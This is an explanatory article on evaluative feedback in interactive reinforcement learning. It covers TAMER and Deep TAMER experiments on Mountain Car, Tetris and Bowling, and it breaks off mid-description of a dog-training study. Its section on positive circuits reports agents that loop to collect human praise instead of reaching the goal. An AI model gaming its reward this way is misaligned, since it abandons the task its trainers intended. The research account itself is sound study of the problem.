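# Evaluative feedback: how people's numerical ratings train a policy while it acts

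## What is evaluative feedback, and how does it differ from other advice?

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgement of what a learning system has just done, expressed as a number that the system can learn from. The number may come from a key press, a spoken "good" or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Usually a programmer writes the rule for that score in advance. With evaluative feedback, a person watches the agent act and supplies all or part of the score during the process. Researchers also call this critique or evaluative advice, and a single judgement is a rating.

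### Two keys and a car

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem for learning agents, a simulated car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a marker at the top of the right-hand one. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. In one experiment from *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nineteen people watch the car on a screen and train it with two keys. The researchers gave them written instructions to press "p" (positive) immediately after behaviour they approved of and "n" (negative) after behaviour they disapproved of, and never to rate something they only expected to happen. The car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate each choice, so a key press referred to a short stretch of driving.

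The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, which in Mountain Car is the car's position and velocity. An *action* is something the agent can do, here accelerate left, accelerate right, or not accelerate. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, often by giving each action a probability. A good policy for Mountain Car is to accelerate in whatever direction the car is already moving. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

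Mountain Car also has its own score, the *task reward*, which needs no observer. In the version that Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) used for *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the car receives −1 at every time step and 0 on reaching the goal, so a faster climb loses fewer points. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1. Bignold and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so if the car receives the penalty three more times before it reaches the goal, its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward would count. Nearly every action would then be worth exactly −1, and the agent could not use the task reward to choose between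 them.

The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose that in some state accelerating right leads to the goal after three penalties and accelerating left leads there after ten. At γ = 0.9 the two action values are −2.71 and −6.51. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin can expect their average, V(s) = −4.61. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus this average, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is +1.90 for right and −1.90 for left. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes it as the relative gain over the average action in that state. Action values in Mountain Car are never positive, while advantages can be positive or negative, and in that respect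 advantages are much more like a pair of keys for "good" and "bad". Researchers disagree about which of these quantities a human rating resembles, and the choice of learning method depends on the answer.

Knox and Stone's agents changed their policies during the drive and kept driving with the changed policies, which is called *online learning*. Bignold and colleagues include this in their definition of interactive reinforcement learning. People give advice while the agent is learning, and nobody resets the agent when new advice comes in, because a reset would amount to building a new agent. Najar and Chetouani's (2020) survey, *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, notes that people can also rate recordings of earlier behaviour, though each rating must still refer to a particular moment in the recording.

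### Judging and instructing

Bignold and colleagues define evaluative advice as information that "critiques current or past behaviour of an agent". Informative advice helps the agent decide what to do, such as a recommended action, an action to avoid, a hint about where to explore, or a fact about the environment. To teach the car to accelerate left, a trainer could press "good" after it does so (evaluative) or press "left" before it acts (informative).

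Evaluation and instruction are not always clearly separate. Najar and Chetouani describe corrective feedback, in which a person responds to an action the agent has already taken by saying what it should have done. This feedback follows the action, as a rating does, but its content is an instruction. Advice is therefore evaluative more because it names no alternative than because it comes after the action. Besides feedback given with two keys, Najar and Chetouani list numbers anywhere between −1 and 1, plain plus-or-minus signals, praise without any blame, and category labels such as "correct". People have delivered evaluative advice by button, speech, gesture and even brain recordings.

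Ratings are attractive because they require little of the person. To recommend an action, someone has to know the right one before the agent moves, whereas a rater only has to recognise a good result. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, quote the proverb "everyone's a critic". Knox and Stone give the example of a simulated helicopter that only an expert could fly, but that anyone able to judge how well it flies could rate. Zhang and colleagues compare the rater to a sports coach who cannot match the athlete but whose comments still help. Knox and Stone also observe that a trainer can sometimes see that things went badly without being able to say why, in which case the trainer can still give a useful rating but not an instruction.

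This argument is plausible, but the Mountain Car experiments hardly test it, because the raters knew how to produce the behaviour they were judging. In Knox and Stone's experiment, trainers with a background in AI drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal policy. Bignold and colleagues explained the solution to every participant beforehand.

Ratings also have a drawback. People can only rate what the agent has already done, so they can't approve the right action until the agent tries it. Knox and Stone suggested a workaround in their second experiment, which used the puzzle game Tetris. They told participants that when the agent wasn't doing what they wanted, they should give negative ratings more often until it made the desired move, then reward that move heavily. An instruction would have led the agent to the move in one step. But Bignold and colleagues acknowledge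 that a person giving instructions may mistakenly steer the agent away from certain actions, and the agent may then never discover that those actions were the best ones.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. A yes/no rating carries at most 1 bit, the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A recommendation among n actions carries up to log₂ n bits, so Bignold and colleagues assign 3 bits to a recommendation among eight actions. The rating can carry less than 1 bit. If exactly one of the eight actions is right and the agent picks at random, an accurate trainer presses "wrong" seven times out of eight, which rules out only one action each time, and the average rating carries about 0.54 bits. The gap narrows with fewer actions, and it disappears in Bignold and colleagues' experiment, because their informative trainers had only a "left"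 key and a "right" key, so each press also carried at most 1 bit.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

A person can also teach by demonstration, which Najar and Chetouani distinguish from advice because the teacher has to carry out the task. The learner records which action the demonstrator took in each state and, in the simplest method, learns to copy it. A demonstration shows the learner what to do at every step, which is far more information than a key press gives. But copying limits the learner to what the demonstrator can do and to the states the demonstrator happened to visit. Zhang and colleagues describe how small copying errors carry the learner into situations for which it has no example, where it makes further errors. Ratings have an advantage here because the trainer judges the agent in whatever states it reaches, as long as someone is watching.

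Comparisons resemble evaluative feedback more closely. The person watches two behaviours, or reads two answers, and says which is better. Najar and Chetouani count this as a form of evaluative feedback, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of guidance, which seems more useful. A comparison carries at most 1 bit, like a yes/no rating, but it gives different information. It ranks two behaviours without showing whether either is good, so preferring one bad drive to another doesn't mean the trainer approves of it. A rating applies to one behaviour, and its sign shows whether the trainer approves. It also needs no second version for comparison, which matters when the agent is in the middle of acting or when a chatbot's user has received only one answer.

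### What the person supplies and what the learner does with it

The form of the advice doesn't determine how the agent learns from it. An agent can add ratings to the task reward (*reward shaping*) or use them to alter its choice of actions directly, leaving the reward unchanged (*policy shaping*). Bignold and colleagues recognise that the kind of advice a person gives is separate from the way the agent uses it. They still treat "evaluative advice" as a synonym for reward shaping and "informative advice" as a synonym for policy shaping, and they built their two test agents on that pairing.

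Evaluative feedback doesn't have to be used as a reward. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues collect ordinary "right" and "wrong" labels and treat them only as evidence about which action the person thinks best. Najar and Chetouani sorted about thirty years of research by the kind of advice people give and how the learner uses it, and found examples of every combination.

| | Reward shaping | Policy shaping |
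|---|---|---|
| **The person judges** | Add +1 or −1 to the task reward, as Bignold and colleagues did | Use the labels as evidence about which action is right, as Griffith and colleagues did |
| **The person instructs** | Give extra reward for taking the recommended action | Make the recommended action more probable |

Najar and Chetouani's own scheme is more detailed than this table. They distinguish four points at which advice can enter: the reward, the estimated values, the policy, and the individual decision. Bignold and colleagues' informative agent simply took whatever action the person recommended, so by their criteria it is an example of "decision biasing" rather than policy shaping.

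Other researchers classify these methods differently. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) argue that yes/no critique shouldn't be called policy shaping, because such methods generally just rule out any action the person has called bad, which steers exploration without changing the policy. That doesn't describe the method of Griffith and colleagues, who say explicitly that they don't prune actions, because labels can be mistaken. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's own table also lists under policy shaping a critique-trained agent for Pac-Man and Frogger, the two games in Griffith and colleagues' experiments. The terminology was still unsettled in 2025, when *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* used "policy shaping" both for the whole family of methods and for one member of it.

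Some of the confusion comes from the word "shaping", which has two established senses. In the older sense, from animal training, shaping a behaviour means rewarding successively better approximations of it. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to roll over begins by rewarding it for lying down. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had studied the principle in the 1930s, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped a behaviour by hand in 1943, when he taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis.

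In reinforcement learning, "shaping" more often has the narrower meaning of adding an extra signal to the task reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write this as R′ = R + F, where R is the task reward, F is the extra signal and R′ is what the agent learns from. A person can supply F during training, or a programmer can write it in advance. Shaping in the animal trainer's sense doesn't require a task reward.

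Knox and Stone meant feedback like an animal trainer's. In their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict the trainer's ratings and chooses the action with the highest prediction. They note that TAMER does not combine the ratings with the task reward, which the experimenters used only to measure how well the car drove. Bignold and colleagues describe TAMER as supplementing the task reward with ratings, which is wrong for the original version. Knox and Stone combined the two later, in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

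Bignold and colleagues also misdescribe Advise, the algorithm that Griffith and colleagues introduced. They say that the person recommends an action for the agent to take, but in the original the person labels an action "right" or "wrong" after the agent has performed it. The error matters because Bignold and colleagues cite Griffith and colleagues' experiments as evidence that agents learn faster from informative advice than from evaluative advice, and suggest that the extra information in a recommendation may have skewed the result. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping and two other ways of using ratings, and no method received extra information, since all of them learned from the same kind of "right" and "wrong" labels from a simulated teacher. Any lead that Advise had came from how it used the labels, so the experiments offer no evidence on whether people should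 judge actions or recommend them.

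## How can an agent learn from ratings alone?

An agent can learn from ratings alone by learning to predict them, as TAMER does. The trainer has a standard, H(s, a), which is the rating he or she would give action a in state s. The agent can't see H, so it uses the key presses it has received so far to learn an estimate, Ĥ(s, a).

Knox and Stone left out the task reward because they wanted the trainer alone to decide what counts as good behaviour. A trainer who preferred a car that rocks gently at the bottom of the valley could teach that instead, as long as Ĥ is flexible enough to represent that preference. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly classifies TAMER as "reward replacement".

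Other researchers had already trained robotic and simulated dogs with methods borrowed from clicker training, in which a trainer clicks to tell a real dog that it has done well. Those systems learned tricks, but nobody scored them against an explicit measure of performance. Knox and Stone wanted a method that would also work in tasks with far more states than a trainer could rate, and whose performance they could measure.

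### Fitting the ratings

TAMER learns by regression, the statistical technique that fits a line through a set of points. The agent describes each combination of state and action by a list of numbers called *features*, f(s, a), and keeps one weight for each feature. Its predicted rating is the weighted sum of the features, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a). When a rating h arrives, the agent subtracts its prediction to get the error and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller:

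w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) f(s, a)

Here α is the step size, a small number that limits how far one rating can move the weights. Suppose the agent predicts +0.2 for an action with a single feature equal to 1, and the trainer presses "p", which counts as +1. The error is 0.8, so with α = 0.1 the prediction rises to 0.28. A second press raises it to 0.352.

The features let a rating affect predictions for similar situations. In Mountain Car, each feature corresponded to one combination of position and velocity, and its value was high when the car was near that combination and fell with distance. A rating for accelerating right at one speed therefore also changed the prediction for accelerating right at slightly different speeds. In Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a falling piece, Knox and Stone computed features for the board before and after each placement and used the differences.

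At every time step, the agent checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step and, if so, updates the weights. It then observes the new state, computes Ĥ for every available action, takes the action with the highest value and waits for the next step.

If the trainer presses nothing, the agent makes no update, rather than treating the silence as a rating of 0. Knox and Stone point out that a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough. Counting silence as 0 would pull every prediction toward zero while nobody pressed a key, and a well-trained policy could gradually get worse after the trainer left. Skipping the update keeps the policy as the trainer left it, but it also means a trainer can't express indifference by staying silent.

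Because the agent simply picks the action with the highest predicted rating, Ĥ has to put the actions in the right order but needn't match the trainer's numbers. If a trainer would rate two actions +1 and −1 and the agent predicts +0.3 and +0.1, it still picks the right one. This matters when ratings are scarce, since a few small updates rarely bring the predictions close to the true values.

Knox and Stone also suspected that H changes during training, because trainers come to expect more as the agent improves. They hadn't tested this, but it influenced their choice of regression method, which had to learn from one rating at a time and follow a changing target. More recently, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) allows for shifts in people's criteria by converting ratings into comparisons within a short time window.

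### Why only the next rating counts

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the return, but a TAMER agent considers only the rating for its current action. This is the same as using ratings as rewards with a discount factor of 0, a setting that would make Mountain Car's task reward useless.

Knox and Stone argue that human ratings are different because an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects. A trainer who sees the car accelerate up the left-hand hill, away from the goal, knows that it is gaining height for a faster run at the other side and can press "p" at once. The judgement about the future is already in the rating, so the agent doesn't need to add up later ratings to find out whether the move was good. An ordinary learner could use H as its reward function, but Knox and Stone considered this unnecessary computation, since H already says which action is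 best. (They later studied how a longer horizon affects what the agent learns.)

The argument also explains why TAMER can learn quickly. Working out which earlier action a reward refers to is called *credit assignment*. It is hard for an ordinary learner because the action could be any earlier one, such as any move in a game that gives a score only at the end. If an attentive trainer responds promptly, the agent only has to consider actions from the last second or so.

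All of this depends on the trainer's foresight. Trainers in Mountain Car had it because they knew how to solve the task. A beginner watching a chess program sacrifice its queen would lack it, and might press "n" for the winning move. Knox and Stone expected that TAMER might need changes for tasks where the trainer can't see some of the behaviour or where its results come late.

### Exploring without random moves

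Reinforcement learners usually take some actions at random, because an agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best may never find a better one. Knox and Stone found that their agents explored enough without any randomness, a result they call counterintuitive. Their explanation is that the trainer's disapproval makes the agent try new actions.

Suppose all three actions in some state have a prediction of 0 and the agent accelerates left. The trainer presses "n", and with a step size of 0.1 and a single feature equal to 1, the prediction for that action drops to −0.1. The other two predictions are now higher, so the agent tries one of those actions next time. The same process takes longer for an action the agent already favours, since a prediction of +0.3 falls below zero only after three presses of "n".

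This only works for actions the trainer recognises as wrong. If the agent has found an acceptable move and the trainer doesn't know of a better one, the trainer won't press "n" and the agent will keep repeating the move. Knox and Stone accept that the agent needs another way of choosing actions when the trainer is unaware of an action or doesn't know its value. TAMER doesn't require greedy choice, so a designer can add random exploration without changing how the agent learns Ĥ.

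### Which action was the key press about?

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so each rating could apply to the latest placement. Mountain Car's 150-millisecond steps are shorter than the 200 milliseconds that Knox and Stone take as the fastest possible human response, so by the time the trainer pressed a key, the car had already begun another action. Slowing the simulation would help, but it could change the character of the task, and it isn't possible with a real helicopter.

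Knox and Stone dealt with this by treating the trainer's delay as a matter of probability. They assume that each key press refers to a single time step and choose a probability density f(x) for the delay, where x is the number of seconds between the step and the press. A step's *credit* is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. If step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is the area under the density between those two times:

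cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The credits for all the steps add up to 1. Trainers sometimes respond to several actions at once, but Knox and Stone expect this to cause only small errors, because the credit is already spread over neighbouring steps.

For Mountain Car, the density was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so every delay in that range is equally likely and no other delay is possible. The range is 0.4 seconds wide, so each tenth of a second in it gets 0.25 of the credit.

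| Step, newest first | Time before the key press | Part inside the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit | Weight after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.15 s | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0.075 |

To update the weights, the agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit and adds up the results, f̄ = Σ cᵢ fᵢ. It then treats this blend as if it were a single action that had received the rating:

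w ← w + α (h − w · f̄) f̄

The last column of the table shows the result for one-hot features, the simplest kind. Each of the four steps has its own feature, which equals 1 for that step and 0 for the others. All weights start at 0, so the predicted rating is 0 and the error is 1. With a step size of 0.2, each weight becomes 0.2 × 1 × the credit. If the same four steps occurred again and the trainer pressed "p" at the same moment, the prediction would be about 0.069 and the error about 0.931, and the weights would rise to about 0.097 for step 2 and 0.145 for steps 3 and 4.

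If the trainer was responding to step 2, steps 3 and 4 received credit by mistake. In Mountain Car this often does no harm, because a good driver holds the same direction for many steps in a row, so neighbouring actions deserve the same rating. It is more of a problem around changes of direction, where a single press can reward both the old direction and the new one, and the agent needs further ratings to separate them.

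### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested the Tetris version with nine trainers and the Mountain Car version with nineteen. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group couldn't program, and none of the trainers knew how the agent learned or which features it used. The experimenters told them to aim for a high task reward.

Each Tetris trainer practised with two agents before training a final one, whose results were used. These final agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by their third game. When Knox and Stone tried Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it cleared only about 30 lines a game after hundreds of games. The closest competitor they found in the literature cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its inventors had rejected that version because it soon got worse.

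The best Tetris programs, however, played far better than any agent the trainers produced. These programs used policy search, which tries many complete policies and keeps modifying the ones that score well.

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Policy search with a genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
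| Policy search with the cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The table has zeros partly because these programs play a hundred games or more before their first update, so a comparison at game three can only favour TAMER. Comparing by number of games also leaves out human effort, including the two practice runs in which each trainer learned how to train.

TAMER's average is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because it comes from only nine games. In game nine, one agent cleared 809 lines, which added about 90 lines to the average for that game. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further, so later changes in score were mostly luck, not changes in policy. Because most trainers stopped early, Knox and Stone's claim that TAMER doesn't lose its skill with further training,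 as many other Tetris learners do, rests on sessions in which one of them was the trainer.

In Mountain Car, each person trained three agents for twenty episodes each, where an episode is one attempt to reach the goal. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice and combined the results of the other two. They compared these results with those of two versions of Sarsa(λ) that used the same kind of features, one tuned to do as well as possible over its first 3 episodes and the other over its first 20.

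On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the version of the autonomous learner tuned for 3 episodes. They also beat the version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents needed fewer time steps than either version. The advantage was smaller than in Tetris, but the comparison is stricter because Knox and Stone ran both methods themselves and carefully tuned the autonomous learner.

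The trainers' results varied widely. Agents taught by the five best trainers did better than both versions of Sarsa(λ) throughout, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone picked out these groups by their results, so chance accounts for some of the gap. A background in computer science didn't explain the gap, since the four trainers without one did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. This supports the claim that lay people can use the method, though four is a small sample.

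Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER agents learn a good policy in very few attempts, while a well-tuned autonomous learner learns a better one after many more. They proposed relying on the trainer early in learning and on the task reward later, and tried this in their next experiments.

### Learning from images

The 2009 agents used a very simple model, a weighted sum of features that Knox and Stone had chosen by hand. An agent that sees only the screen has a much harder problem. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, which has many layers of adjustable weights and can pick out patterns in images.

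They tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. About 20 times per second, the agent chooses among four actions (up, down, bowl and do nothing). Its state consists of the two latest screen images in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, for a total of 51,200 numbers.

A network trained from scratch on inputs of 51,200 numbers normally needs far more examples than one person can rate. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained the part that processes images before collecting any ratings. They recorded screens from an agent playing at random and used them to train an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each input and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from the compressed version. Reconstruction works only if the encoder preserves what distinguishes one screen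 from another. Their encoder compressed the 51,200 numbers to 100. They then discarded the decoder, froze the encoder and used the ratings to train only a small network that took the encoder's output and had one output for each action.

Even the small network has about 2,000 weights, but a trainer gave on the order of 1,000 ratings in a session. The original TAMER used each rating once. Deep TAMER stores every rating in a *feedback replay buffer*, together with the states and actions it may refer to, and learns from it repeatedly. The network updates as soon as a new rating arrives, so that the trainer sees an effect, and also every 10 time steps using a random sample from the buffer. Trainers gave a rating about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network made about four updates from new ratings and ten from stored ones.

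Warnell and colleagues also changed how a rating applies to several actions. The original method blends the actions by their credits and compares the rating with the prediction for the blend. Deep TAMER compares the rating with each action separately and uses the credit w to decide how much each comparison counts:

loss = w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Suppose two actions share the credit for a rating of +1 equally, and the agent predicts +0.6 for one and +1.4 for the other. In the original method, the weighted prediction is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1, so there is no error and neither prediction changes. In Deep TAMER, both predictions move toward 1. Warnell and colleagues thought this fitted better with the idea that people rate individual actions. Deep TAMER also moves the prediction for an action toward the weighted average of the ratings that tend to follow it, whether or not the trainer had that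 action in mind.

### The Bowling experiment

Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER, and nine trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images. In both groups, the trainers first played two games, which gave the experimenters a score for comparison. They then practised giving feedback for ten minutes. The experimenter reset the agent, and they trained it for fifteen minutes.

After seven minutes, the Deep TAMER agents scored higher on average than their trainers. After fifteen, they scored higher on average than a professional game tester had in an earlier study. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful, and neither did two autonomous deep reinforcement learning methods in the same fifteen minutes. Earlier autonomous agents had scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270, even after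 days of training.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, take this as confirmation that the trainer's skill doesn't limit the agent's. The result supports that claim more directly than the Mountain Car experiments could, because here the experimenters measured how well each trainer played. But two games give little evidence of anyone's ability, and a person can know where the ball should go without being quick enough with the controls. The agents may have surpassed their trainers more in execution than in understanding of the game.

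The experiment also doesn't show which change mattered, because the two groups differed in the network, encoder, replay buffer and loss all at once. Warnell and colleagues attribute the original method's failure to its linear model, which is plausible for images, but they didn't test each change separately. They chose most settings by intuition and used only one game, because sessions with people are hard to arrange.

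They did test the assumption about delay. Their standard density was uniform between 0.2 and 4 seconds, which at 20 steps per second spreads each rating over about 76 steps, compared with three in the Mountain Car example. For comparison, eight people trained agents with a density that Knox and Stone had used as an illustration, which peaks early and then falls. Agents trained with the uniform density scored higher. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, so their ratings came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that caused the result. The early-peaking density gives only about 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, while the uniform density gives them more than half.

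Knox and Stone's original reason for looking only at the next rating was that a trainer foresees where an action will lead. The Bowling trainers don't quite fit that description, because they mostly waited to see the result. The method still worked because the result came within four seconds and the delay window was long enough to reach back to the throw. In a game where the result took a minute to appear, a window long enough to reach back to the action responsible would cover more than a thousand actions.

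Autonomous agents have since outscored the average human player at Bowling, so ratings are no longer the only way to train a good Bowling agent. *Agent57* (2020) reports a score of 251 for its agent, against 161 for the average human, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports 262 for a newer agent after 200 million frames of play. The trainers' advantage is speed, as in Tetris. At the console's 60 frames per second, 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play, compared with fifteen minutes for a Deep TAMER trainer.

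### What later researchers did with it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on a family of methods companies use to train chatbots, names TAMER as one of the first papers with a similar approach. In both, people judge behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the policy is based on those predictions. The best-known early example of the methods in the textbook, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, used comparisons instead of ratings and then ran an ordinary reinforcement learner on the predictions. Warnell and colleagues point out that this training took about 10 million steps in a simulator, whereas Deep TAMER learned in real time and could run on a consumer laptop.

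Deep TAMER became a standard baseline for new methods. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, compared it with their own method in Minecraft. They also complained that Deep TAMER's inventors, Warnell and colleagues, hadn't reported how many ratings a trainer needs to produce the desired behaviour. Warnell and colleagues do mention roughly 1,000 ratings per session, but not how many it took before an agent played well. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) criticises Deep TAMER for being unable to use a task reward even where one exists, and adds one.

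*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) reports the largest test of Deep TAMER, in which fifty people each trained an agent on three games. Deep TAMER predicts a rating for every possible action and picks the action with the highest one. This works for four buttons but not for actions that can take any value, such as the coordinates of the next point to move to. *CREW* therefore added a network that proposes an action and learns to propose ones with higher predicted ratings. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used the same version as a baseline for a method with finer ratings, and shortened the delay window from 4 seconds to 1 for the two games set in a maze.

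The fifty trainers spent five minutes on a simplified bowling game and ten on each maze game. Agents trained by the fifteen people who did best in a set of cognitive tests beat autonomous learners by an average of 10 points at bowling, given the same training time, and learned faster when searching a maze for treasure. They did no better than autonomous learners at hide-and-seek, where the agent has to catch an opponent that runs away. The results for all fifty trainers were similar, and Zhang, Ji and Chen concluded that the method has difficulty with more complex tasks.

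## What goes wrong when ratings are treated as ordinary rewards?

An agent that treats ratings as ordinary rewards may learn to avoid finishing its task. Unlike a TAMER agent, it adds up all the ratings it expects to receive, and it can often collect more of them by moving in circles than by reaching the goal.

### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose a robot is one step from its goal. If it steps forward, the trainer gives +1 and the episode ends. If it steps back, the trainer gives −0.5, and when it returns to where it was, the trainer gives +1 because it is moving the right way again. Each of these ratings is reasonable. But the robot can repeat the two moves for ever, and the return from doing so is

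−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 0.4 / 0.19, or about 2.1, while finishing is worth 1, so the robot chooses the loop. The two are worth the same when γ is about 0.82. Below that, finishing is worth more, because the blame comes first in the loop and the discount shrinks the praise that follows.

| γ | Return from looping for ever | Return from finishing |
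|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |

The trainer could give the last step a higher rating. At γ = 0.9 any rating above 2.1 would be enough, but at γ = 0.99 the rating would have to be about 25. At γ = 1 no rating is high enough, because every trip round the loop adds another 0.5.

Knox and Stone named this the *positive circuits* problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). A positive circuit is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to the state it started from and earns ratings that add up to more than zero. Researchers already knew the problem from rewards written by programmers, who can avoid it by making the extra rewards cancel out around every loop (potential-based shaping). A trainer pressing keys is unlikely to follow that rule.

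Knox and Stone expected positive circuits to be common because trainers praise more than they blame. They cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 people gave more positive ratings than negative ones in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Over all of training, 69.8% of the ratings were positive, similar to the 66% in Bignold and colleagues' study. Knox and Stone then checked the records of 46 of their own trainers, 27 for Tetris and 19 for Mountain Car. All but one gave more praise than blame, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

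### What happened as the agents looked further ahead

Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) brings together six experiments on this problem. In the first, they reused the ratings from the 2009 Mountain Car study. They fitted a rating model Ĥ to each of the 19 trainers' final sessions, used it as the reward function for a version of Sarsa(λ), and ran the learner for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the goal.

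At a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, the learner earned more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and each agent kept repeating roughly the same circuit. The ratings were the same at every discount factor, so changes in the trainers' behaviour can't explain the difference. But the trainers had rated agents that considered only the next rating, and they might have rated a far-sighted agent differently.

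The second experiment allowed for that. Forty-two people, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot used a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 throughout, so the trainers could adapt to it. Knox and Stone wanted any failure to come from what the robot was maximising, not from slow learning, so they gave it a map of the maze and had it recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move. The calculation, called *value iteration*, is

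V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the square that action a leads to. They call the combination of TAMER's rating model and value iteration VI-TAMER.

A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Success became rarer as γ rose. Knox and Stone give the success rates only as a chart, but their significance tests imply that the robot reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. These groups are small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

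Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a *higher* ratio of praise to blame than those that did. Of the 42 rating models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Even half of the trainers who gave more blame than praise had created one.

The trainers adapted to some extent. At γ = 0 all of them gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more blame. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The tendency to praise therefore depends partly on how the agent reacts. But most trainers with far-sighted robots didn't adapt enough, or soon enough, to get their robots to the water every time.

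### Praise as a message

Positive circuits can arise even when people don't give more praise than criticism. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), the psychologists Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people mean their ratings as incentives. If so, people should avoid creating loops that a reward-seeking learner could exploit.

Participants trained cartoon dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog had to follow a path from the bottom-left tile to a house at the top right by going up, up, right and right. The other four tiles were a garden it had to stay out of. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 single moves, each made by a different dog, covering every possible move from every tile. They responded with a slider that ran from −1 (a mild electric shock) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to +1 (a few treats).

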